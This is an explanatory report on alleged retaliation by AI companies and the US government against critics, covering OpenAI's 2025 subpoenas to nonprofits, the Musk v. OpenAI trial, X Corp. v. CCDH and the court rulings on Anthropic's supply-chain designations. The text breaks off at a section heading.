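# Retaliation by AI companies against critical organizations and researchers: the documented record

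## AI companies, their critics and the means of pressure between them

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Their critics, who are more numerous and much poorer, say that the companies release models too soon, keep quiet about risks, or break promises they made when they needed money and goodwill. Some critics also accuse the companies of retaliation, which means harming a person or group for criticizing them. The best-known accusation concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In 2025 it served legal demands for documents on several nonprofits that had opposed its plans. Other accusations come from researchers who lost their jobs, departing staff whose contracts forbade criticism, and testers who lost their accounts.

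### What the critics need from the companies

A company's hold over a critic depends mostly on what the critic needs from it.

Watchdog and policy nonprofits depend least on AI companies. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group founded in 1971, treats AI as one industry among many. Encode, which young activists founded, works on AI legislation, and the Midas Project tracks whether AI companies keep their public promises. Such groups are funded by donations and grants, and they can do most of their work from public documents. Some do want a company's goodwill, because access to the company gives them a better chance of changing a policy. Their small size makes them vulnerable. Encode and the Midas Project each have a handful of staff, so a legal demand that a large firm would simply pass to its lawyers can take weeks of their time.

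Outside evaluators, by contrast, depend on AI companies for model access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people using them, both need permission to use a company's models. This can range from an ordinary account to early or deeper access for selected testers, and before a model's release only the company can grant it. Most evaluators would not call themselves critics, but an evaluator whose findings embarrass a company risks its future access, even if nobody at the company ever mentions the report.

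Academic and independent testers usually use the same kinds of accounts as other customers. Much of their work is red teaming, which means trying to make a model fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. Red teamers deliberately ask for output that the company forbids, so they can look just like customers with bad intentions. Some testers also rely on free credits or research grants from the companies. Those who study publicly downloadable models don't need permission.

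Employees have the most at stake and also know the most, because outsiders can rarely tell when a company has skipped a safety test. A current employee depends on the company for pay, information and sometimes a work visa. A former employee no longer draws a salary but may still hold vested equity, which is company shares or similar units the employee has already earned. At a fast-growing private company, those shares can be worth more than everything else the person owns, and the owner can often sell them only when the company arranges a sale. Former employees also have to find their next job in a small industry.

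### The means of pressure

A company that wanted to hurt a critic could do any of the following.

- It can sue the critic, or serve a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony that lawyers in a US lawsuit can usually issue without a judge's prior approval.
- It can write silence into a contract, most directly with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person to criticize the other party even with true statements.
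- It can dismiss an employee.
- It can suspend the account through which a tester uses its models.
- It can withdraw the early or deeper access that an evaluator's work requires, or simply not renew it.
- It can attack the critic in public, for instance by suggesting that a rival pays for the criticism.
- It can refuse to engage, and stop answering questions or inviting the critic to meetings.

Companies also do all of these things to people who have never criticized them, so accusations of retaliation are hard to test. Most of these measures also don't work against a critic who doesn't depend on the company. OpenAI cannot dismiss Encode's staff, for example, and Encode can lobby for a bill without a ChatGPT account. Against such a group, a company is left mostly with the courts and the press, and the best-known dispute went through a court.

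### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the founders worried about any one person or profit-seeking company controlling advanced AI. One founder, Elon Musk, who already ran Tesla and SpaceX, gave $38 million over several years. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. They could not agree on whether Musk would control it, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion in it over the next four years. In 2023 Musk started a competitor, xAI.

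The nonprofit's board still governed the whole structure, and in November 2023 it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The episode frightened investors. Fortune (2025) reported that they told Altman they did not want the board to be able to endanger their money again. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have given them what they wanted. The nonprofit would have given up control in return for shares, and the for-profit arm would have become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

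Opponents had a legal argument against this as well as a moral one. Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward* explains that a nonprofit's assets may carry special restrictions because of their charitable purpose. Control over OpenAI was arguably the nonprofit's most valuable asset.

Musk took the argument to a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit while the case went on, and she refused in March 2025. She wrote that it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). But she offered an early trial on that claim, years before the rest of the case could be ready, because she thought the public interest was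 large enough to justify one.

The nonprofits mostly turned instead to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have stopped the plan or set terms for it. Public Citizen began pressing California's attorney general in January 2024. A coalition of California foundations and community groups followed, former OpenAI employees and academics wrote an open letter, and in 2025 the Midas Project helped publish a dossier on OpenAI's governance. These groups wanted the charity to keep control, or at least to receive full value for it, whereas Musk wanted the courts to undo the for-profit business of a company he competed with.

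The two efforts met in one place, Musk's lawsuit. Encode filed an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, supporting Musk's request to block the conversion. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file their own brief. Supporting the same motion is weak evidence of common funding or direction, but it did put some of OpenAI's nonprofit critics in the file of a case that OpenAI was fighting against a very rich rival.

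In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of a campaign to damage it through press attacks, "harassing legal claims" and "a sham bid" for its assets. The bid was an offer of about $97 billion from investors Musk had assembled. The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims* reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims proceed that August. Her ruling opened the way to discovery on them, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side collects evidence from the other and from outsiders. OpenAI could now say that it needed to know who was helping Musk, and it issued its subpoenas to nonprofits in this case.

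The restructuring ended in a compromise. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It completed the rest on October 28, 2025, after the two attorneys general had obtained commitments on safety and governance. The business became OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and kept the power to appoint its directors. Microsoft received about 27 percent. Critics had won something, though it is hard to say how much. By the time of the trial the two boards had the same members except for one person, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) judged the nonprofit's ability to overrule the company to be only theoretical.

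### The trial of Musk v. OpenAI

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to end Musk's case without a trial. OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and part of a "pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Shortly before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims, according to Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. The three remaining claims were that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company had breached a charitable trust, that they had unjustly enriched themselves by doing so, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. Musk wanted the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion, by his own expert's estimate, and wanted Altman and Brockman removed.

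The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and was divided into two phases. A jury would hear the evidence on liability and advise the judge, who would hear the evidence on remedies without the jury. On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late.

Musk had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm had existed since 2019. The judge had twice declined to decide this point herself because it depended on disputed facts, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). She immediately accepted the jury's answer and dismissed the claims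 from the bench, including the one against Microsoft. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that a short written ruling would follow.

The jury answered only the questions about timing on its verdict form, which is reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found that Musk was "sitting on" his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. Musk said that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The jury made neither finding. It also did not decide on OpenAI's defense that Musk's own conduct, in hiring away its staff to build a rival, should count against him.

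Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had hinted the appeal would be difficult, since appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. The trial had covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims. The rest were still pending after the verdict, as were OpenAI's counterclaims. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told reporters that he would ask for permission to appeal before those claims were resolved.

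The outcome settles very little for the nonprofits. The jury did not have to decide whether the restructuring wronged the public, and it heard no claim that Musk had organized OpenAI's other critics. To assess whether OpenAI had good grounds to suspect those critics, readers have to look at the subpoenas and at what judges said about them.

### Two California bills

Some of the same groups also fought the companies in California's legislature. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A milder successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Encode co-sponsored both bills,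 so it had opposed OpenAI on two fronts by the time it received the company's subpoena.

### What critics say they are afraid of

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that "some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation" and pointed to earlier cases across the industry. Six of them signed anonymously.

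*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that some researchers outside the companies feared "account suspensions or legal reprisal" for testing models or publishing what they found. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that he believed OpenAI had used its fight with Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

Fear of retaliation, whether or not it is accurate, can lead people to give up lawful speech, which is known as a chilling effect. A researcher who decides not to publish leaves no dismissal or lawsuit to examine. If the companies do retaliate, critics who stay silent may be making a sensible choice, and the remedy has to come from the companies or the law. If the companies mostly do not, critics are giving up speech for no good reason, and every new accusation that goes beyond its evidence adds to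 the loss.

The factual question is which of these acts a company committed because of criticism, and which it would have committed against anyone in the same position. Whether the acts that were retaliation give a critic today good reason to keep quiet is a matter of judgment.

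## What counts as retaliation and what counts as ordinary business conduct

Retaliation has three parts: someone criticizes an actor, the actor harms the critic, and it does so because of the criticism. An invented case shows how each part can be missing. Dana, an independent tester, publishes a report showing that a company's chatbot will write convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. Two weeks later the company closes her account, and she can't continue her work.

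If a company closes a researcher's account because her credit card has expired, and she has published nothing, she loses access just as she would through retaliation, but the company isn't punishing her for anything she said. Criticism includes lobbying for a bill, filing an amicus brief, and publishing test results that embarrass the company, even if the researcher never writes a harsh word about it. Hiring away the company's engineers and turning down its contract terms aren't criticism, although people who turn down a contract often say why in public.

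Suppose the company leaves Dana's account alone and publishes a blog post arguing that her prompts were unrealistic. She may find the post unfair, but she can still do everything she could do before, so the post is not a harmful act.

The causal link is the hard part to establish. Suppose an automatic filter closes every account that asks for phishing emails, and it closed 400 that week, most of them belonging to people who never published anything. The timing and the harm are the same as before, but the company would have closed Dana's account anyway. This is ordinary business conduct, an act the company would have taken against anyone in the same position. Then suppose thirty of the 400, including Dana, write in to say they are researchers, and the staff restore every account except hers. The closure was ordinary, but the refusal to restore her account probably wasn't. Dana's violation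 of the rule doesn't explain the refusal, because the other twenty-nine broke it too.

Companies often act for several reasons at once. Such an act counts as retaliation if, without the criticism, the company would not have done it or would have done something milder.

### Threats, rules, lawsuits and rebuttals

A threat differs from retaliation in that it comes before the criticism. If Dana decides not to publish because the company warns her that she would lose the account, it has silenced her without retaliating. Threats may well suppress more criticism than punishments do. A non-disparagement clause is a standing threat of this kind, and it leads to retaliation only when the company uses it against someone who spoke.

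Enforcing a rule against everyone is ordinary business conduct, even when a critic is among those it hurts. A rule that only critics would break is harder to classify. A ban on publishing test results formally applies to every customer, but it restrains only those with results to publish, so it works much more like a threat than a neutral rule.

A company in a lawsuit has to collect evidence, and its critics may hold some of it. A useful test is whether the company's lawyers would have sent the same demand to an outsider who was just as likely to have relevant documents but had never criticized the company. If so, the critic has no special complaint. A demand that reaches well beyond the case, such as one for information about everyone who funds the critic, needs another explanation. US law gives groups a limited privilege against revealing their supporters.

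Answering criticism with argument isn't retaliation, however sharp the argument. The distinction is less clear when a company stops discussing the criticism and says that a rival is paying for it. Readers should probably know if that is true, but an accusation made without evidence can harm a small nonprofit by driving away its donors.

### How US courts test for retaliation

Three Supreme Court cases supply most of the tests.

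In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the Supreme Court decided how harmful an act must be to count as retaliation. Sheila White drove a forklift at a railway yard in Tennessee. After she complained that her foreman harassed her because she was a woman, the railway moved her to harder and dirtier track work, and later suspended her without pay for 37 days. It eventually reinstated her with back pay and argued that she had suffered no legally significant harm. The Court disagreed, holding that an act is harmful enough if it might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining. Petty slights don't qualify, but circumstances matter. A new work schedule may matter little to most people but a great deal to a mother with children at school. By the same reasoning, a subpoena can be a serious harm to a very small nonprofit.

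*Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977) set a test for whether protected speech caused an employer's decision. Fred Doyle, an untenured Ohio teacher, telephoned a radio station about his principal's memo on teachers' dress. The school board then declined to renew his contract, citing both the call and obscene gestures he had made to students. The Court held that Doyle had to show that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision, but that the board could still win by showing it would have let him go anyway. The Court reasoned that otherwise a poorly performing employee could protect his job by saying something controversial shortly before the decision.

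A defendant must show that it *would* have made the same decision anyway. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of the two Anthropic rulings discussed below, repeats an appeals court's warning that showing it *could* have done so isn't enough. AI companies write their terms of service so broadly that they could close almost any red teamer's account on most days, so a critic's violation of those terms is weak evidence about why the company acted.

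The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is thin, and who bears it varies. Once a public employee like Doyle shows that speech was a motivating factor, the employer must prove that it would have acted anyway. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Court required people who bring retaliation claims under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, to prove that the employer would not otherwise have acted.

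*McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) deals with pretext, a stated reason that is not the real reason for an act. After McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, he protested against its treatment of Black workers and joined a "stall-in" that blocked the roads to its plant with cars. He later applied when the company advertised for mechanics, and it turned him down, citing the stall-in. The Supreme Court said that Green first had to show facts that suggested discrimination, the company then had to give a lawful reason for rejecting him, and Green could then try to show that this reason was a pretext. The Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something equally serious. Courts now use the same method in retaliation cases, comparing the critic with someone who broke the same rule but hadn't criticized.

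Most critics of AI companies can't rely on these cases. White and Green sued under Title VII, which protects people who oppose discrimination at work. It doesn't protect people who object that a chatbot was released too early, though whistleblower statutes cover some such complaints. Doyle relied on the First Amendment, which restrains governments, including the public school board that employed him. A private company that closes a critic's account, ends a research grant or drops an evaluator from its testing program often breaks no US law, so long as it keeps its contracts. An act can therefore be retaliation in the ordinary sense and still be lawful. The courts' questions are still useful in such cases because they help identify why a company acted, whether or not the act was legal.

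### Six signs and four grades

People outside a company can rarely see why it acted, so most of the evidence is indirect. The cases suggest six things to look for.

| Sign | What points toward retaliation | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The act follows soon after the criticism, or after the company learned of it | A product launch or a lawsuit can prompt both the criticism and the act |
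| Fit between the stated reason and the scope of the act | The act goes much further than the reason requires | Some lawyers and security teams overreach with everybody |
| Treatment of comparators | Non-critics who did the same thing got off more lightly | Good comparators are scarce when only a few groups have deep access |
| Departure from normal practice | The company skipped the warning, review or appeal it usually gives | A new kind of problem has no normal practice yet |
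| Statements of motive | Someone with authority over the act tied it to the criticism | The person who sounded angry may not have made the decision |
| Conduct after objection | The company changes its explanation, or behaves as if it never believed it | A quick reversal can mean an honest mistake, or only bad publicity |

Timing, comparators and statements of motive don't deserve equal weight. Timing is the weakest evidence of retaliation, because active critics publish so often that almost anything that happens to them will follow some criticism. It is more useful for ruling retaliation out, since a company can't punish a report it hasn't heard of. Comparators are the best evidence when they exist. A statement of motive is nearly as good if it comes from the person who made the decision, but close to worthless if it comes from a colleague on social media.

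The result is one of four grades:

- Documented: a court has found that criticism caused the act, or the company has admitted it, or the company's own records show it.
- Probable: several signs agree, and the ordinary explanation leaves something important unexplained.
- Ambiguous: ordinary business conduct explains the act about as well as retaliation does.
- No sign: a critic came to harm, and only suspicion connects the harm to the criticism.

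Each grade applies to a single act, because the same company may treat a critic fairly on one occasion and vindictively on another. A grade of "No sign" doesn't rule out retaliation, because a company that takes legal advice before it punishes a critic will leave few signs. The grades therefore probably miss careful retaliation more often than clumsy retaliation.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

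Two disputes that reached judges show how to apply these signs. In one, X Corp., which runs Elon Musk's social network X, sued the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023 over reports that hate speech and misinformation were flourishing on the site. Its claims included breach of contract and a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, according to Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The contract claim rested on X's terms of service, which forbid scraping, the automated collection of posts. CCDH had scraped posts for its research. X did not sue for defamation, which would have meant arguing that the reports were false.

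Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024 and wrote that it was about punishing the defendants for their speech. He relied partly on a California statute that lets defendants end a weak lawsuit early if it targets speech on a public issue.

X's stated reason fit the scope of its lawsuit very poorly. X said it was enforcing a rule about scraping, but it sought millions of dollars for the advertisers who left after the reports came out. Scraping may put a load on a website's servers, but it doesn't drive away advertisers, whereas a report about hate speech might. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* makes the same objection, that X was using a contract claim to collect damages for harm to its reputation. The institute and EFF both filed briefs on CCDH's side, so they are not neutral, but X's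 own complaint shows the mismatch.

In the same summer that X sued CCDH, it also sued Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, so critics were not the only scrapers it objected to. This gives some support for the view that X was enforcing a real rule against scraping, but it doesn't explain why X asked CCDH to pay for the effect of its reports.

The grade is "documented" because it rests on a trial judge's finding. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where EFF and other groups asked the court to uphold the dismissal. It is unclear whether the court has ruled. Even if the finding stands, it protects critics less than it may seem to. X lost because its legal claims were bad, not because US law forbids private companies to retaliate. A company with the same motive and a sound contract claim might have won.

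### The Anthropic designations

In the other dispute, an AI company was the critic and the US government was accused of retaliation, so the First Amendment applied. In late 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to let the military use its model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

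On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations, dated March 3, rested on two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court.

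In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The government had already told the appeals court that Lin's ruling should not guide its decision because the designations were separate acts under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

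The two laws differ. Section 3252, the statute in Lin's case, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while section 4713, the one before the D.C. Circuit, covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, held that manipulation needs no bad intent, because what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief on Anthropic's side, quotes that line with alarm in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law for deceptive saboteurs, and on that view it doesn't cover a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms.

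This explains how the courts could disagree about what a supply-chain risk is, but not why they disagreed about retaliation, since neither statute overrides the First Amendment. Both courts held that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech and that the government had done it serious harm, but they disagreed about whether the speech caused the harm.

Katsas concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department still included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025. The department also kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons. It acted only when Anthropic refused the term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints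 the passage.

Lin used the same form of argument but reached the opposite conclusion, that publicity caused the punishment. The restrictions had also been in place for two years, during which the government gave Anthropic a high security clearance and praised its work. The private negotiations stayed polite. Nobody in the government mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

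Both arguments have a gap. Katsas is right that the department's demand was new, so two quiet years under the old terms are weak evidence of how the department would treat a refusal. Hegseth also made his threat two days before Amodei's statement, and the threat depended on whether Anthropic agreed to the term, not on whether it stayed silent. But the press was already covering the dispute, so the threat doesn't show what would have happened to a company that refused in private.

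The judges also weighed the other evidence of motive differently. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "arrogance". Katsas thought that such language is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official act is lawful, and that the post was fundamentally about the contract. Lin took it as direct evidence of motive. She also had stronger evidence in the four-page memo that justified the designation, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit had excused hostile remarks in a sheet of talking points, but Lin distinguished that case because the order itself contained no such remarks.

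Lin noted that officials departed from normal practice by announcing the punishment on social media before they had made the findings the law requires. She also noted that the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic on March 4, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. She thought nobody would behave this way toward a company they believed might sabotage them.

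The two courts also saw the facts about the technology differently. The D.C. Circuit stressed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't reach or change a model once the military has installed it. She traced refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

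Two further differences, in the burden of proof and in what each court reviewed, probably contributed most to the different results. Once Lin found that speech had been a substantial factor, the government had to prove that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, and she held that it had not proved this. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion, and he gave the department more deference because the subject was national security. Lin reviewed the designation together with the president's order and the ban on contractors. These measures reached agencies with no part in national security and private deals with no link to the military, far beyond any worry about software in weapons systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which fits the stated reason much better.

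The acts therefore deserve separate grades. The exclusion from the department's supply chain is ambiguous. The memo shows that Anthropic's criticism counted against it, but the department also had an ordinary reason to drop a supplier that wouldn't allow the unrestricted use it wanted, and Hegseth had threatened to do so over the contract alone. The government-wide ban and the order to contractors are probable retaliation, because a failed negotiation over military use doesn't explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude. Lin's finding would normally make that grade "documented", but she used the same reasoning about cause for all the acts, and a higher court has since rejected it for one of them.

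Neither ruling is necessarily final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

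## OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to nonprofits: who received them and what they demanded

At least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI's restructuring have said that the company subpoenaed them in 2025 (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*). OpenAI issued the subpoenas in Musk's lawsuit, although none of the seven was a party to the case. The total may be higher, since recipients don't have to disclose a subpoena.

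In September, the San Francisco Standard reported that the subpoenas demanded documents about Musk and Meta, which made them sound fairly narrow. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, knew that his demanded more, but SB 53, the California AI safety bill that Encode co-sponsored, had not yet become law. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, quotes him as saying he held back because he didn't want the bill to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. Governor Newsom signed it at the end of September, and Calvin described the subpoena on X on October 10. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, added his own account.

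Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied by publishing the list of requests to Encode and then the subpoena to Johnston. The blogger thezvi transcribed the Encode list in full and summarized the Johnston subpoena in *OpenAI #15*, a post fiercely critical of the company. The evidence for the other groups comes mostly from their own and their allies' accounts of the documents.

### The seven recipients

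Besides Encode and the Midas Project, the known recipients are the San Francisco Foundation, which makes grants in the Bay Area; Ekō, which runs online petitions aimed at corporations; the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on large-scale risks from AI; Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST); and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

Most of the recipients had joined a public campaign against the restructuring. The Midas Project and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, released *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page dossier on the company. The Midas Project also organized *An Open Letter to OpenAI*, which asked for openness about the restructuring and drew more than 10,000 signatures. Former OpenAI employees and academics helped write another open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of California foundations and community groups,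 had more than 60 member organizations by January 2026, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee who worked on *Not For Private Gain*, matched four of the recipients to their campaigns in a post that thezvi reproduces.

| Recipient | Date of service | Individuals also served | Link to the Musk lawsuit | Campaign against the restructuring |
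|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | August 2025 | Nathan Calvin, general counsel; by one account also Sneha Revanur, founder | Amicus brief supporting Musk's request to block the conversion | *An Open Letter to OpenAI*; *Not For Private Gain* |
| The Midas Project | August 19, 2025 (attempt in person; the papers then came by email) | Tyler Johnston, founder | No amicus brief | *The OpenAI Files*; *An Open Letter to OpenAI* |
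| Future of Life Institute | October 2, 2025 | Max Tegmark, president, in August | None reported | None reported |
| San Francisco Foundation | Not public | None reported | None reported | Eyes on OpenAI |
| Ekō | Not public | None reported | No amicus brief | Its own petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Not public | None reported | No amicus brief | *Not For Private Gain* |
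| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | By September 2025 | Jeffrey Gardner, apparently its chair | None reported | Opposed the conversion; no joint campaign reported |

Encode is the only recipient known to have taken any part in Musk's lawsuit. The court accepted amicus briefs from Encode and Delaware's attorney general but refused one from twelve former OpenAI employees, according to the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*. Page concluded that the groups he knew of had in common their campaigning against the restructuring, and that the lawsuit could explain at most one of the subpoenas.

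Accounts differ on which individuals OpenAI subpoenaed. Calvin and Johnston have described their own subpoenas, and Field reports Tegmark's. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, which relays the San Francisco Standard's report, adds Revanur, whom the later accounts don't name as a recipient, and Jeffrey Gardner, who teaches test preparation for law school applicants in New York. OpenAI called Gardner a "prop" used to hide the identity of one of its opponents. A company called Tesla Place, LLC owns the house he lives in, and OpenAI took this as a sign of a connection to Musk.

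The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* describes the person living in that house as CANI's chair, so Gardner is presumably the chair. The owners, an elderly couple, told the Standard they had named the company after their street, formerly Tesla Street.

Many groups that did similar work have not reported a subpoena. The Tech Oversight Project, which put its name to *The OpenAI Files* alongside the Midas Project, had not reported one by late October. Neither had most of the organizations in Eyes on OpenAI.

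### The nine requests to Encode

The list Kwon published distinguishes "You" from "ENCODE" repeatedly, which suggests it comes from the subpoena addressed to Calvin. If so, the requests covered his personal phone and email as well as the organization's files. This fits his complaint that OpenAI wanted his private texts.

Six of the nine requests concern Musk, or people and groups that OpenAI thought might be working with him.

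- Request 1 asked for everything about any part Musk had played in forming Encode. Revanur started the organization in 2020, when she was 15.
- Request 2 asked about coordination with Musk, Meta, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg or FLI in anything Encode did or said about OpenAI or the lawsuit.
- Request 3 asked for all communications with the same people and groups about OpenAI or the lawsuit, plus any document that referred to those communications.
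- Request 4 covered donations, grants, loans and investments from Musk or his companies, including any that someone had merely contemplated.
- Request 8 asked whether Musk had been involved in *An Open Letter to OpenAI*.
- Request 9 asked about the letter of intent of February 10, 2025, which set out the bid by Musk's investors, and about any other bid for OpenAI or part of it.

Several of these requests also name Jared Birchall and Shivon Zilis, two close associates of Musk. OpenAI had separately subpoenaed both for their electronic communications, and in early September it told the judge that neither had complied, MLex (2025) reported. They acknowledged delays but said they were making progress.

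The requests mention Meta because Musk had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into the bid. By August 29 a magistrate judge had blocked further discovery on the bid and on any role Meta had played in it, at least for the time being, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). The ruling probably left request 9, and the Meta parts of requests 2 and 3, with little support only weeks after Encode had received them.

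Request 3 is broader than it looks because it includes FLI. FLI and Encode both work on AI risk, and groups that campaign on the same subject write to each other about it. The request covered every such message between them that touched on OpenAI, whether or not it mentioned Musk. Request 9 is similarly broad and, read literally, would cover an email in which two Encode employees discussed a news story about the bid.

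In Request 5, OpenAI asked for documents "sufficient to show" who all of Encode's funders were, how much they had given, and when. That wording made the request fairly easy to meet, because a single spreadsheet might be enough. But the spreadsheet would also have included every donor with no connection to Musk.

In Request 6, OpenAI demanded all documents and communications about its governance or organizational structure, and any change to either. The request doesn't mention Musk. Encode had campaigned on this subject, so the request would have covered its drafts, internal strategy and messages to allies.

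Request 7 concerned SB 53, which the legislature was still debating when the subpoena arrived. OpenAI asked for all documents and communications about the bill "or its potential impact on OpenAI". This included any about Musk's involvement but wasn't limited to them. Calvin said that OpenAI was demanding his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The request doesn't list those people, but it covers anything he wrote to them about the bill.

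Kwon replied that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that the text as a whole was clearly about Musk. The number of requests about Musk gives his second claim some support, but the volume of documents each request covers gives it less. Calvin says that Encode has never spoken to Musk or taken money from him. If that is true, requests 1, 4 and 8 call for no documents, and most of what Encode would have had to search for and hand over falls under requests 6 and 7.

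### How the other subpoenas compare

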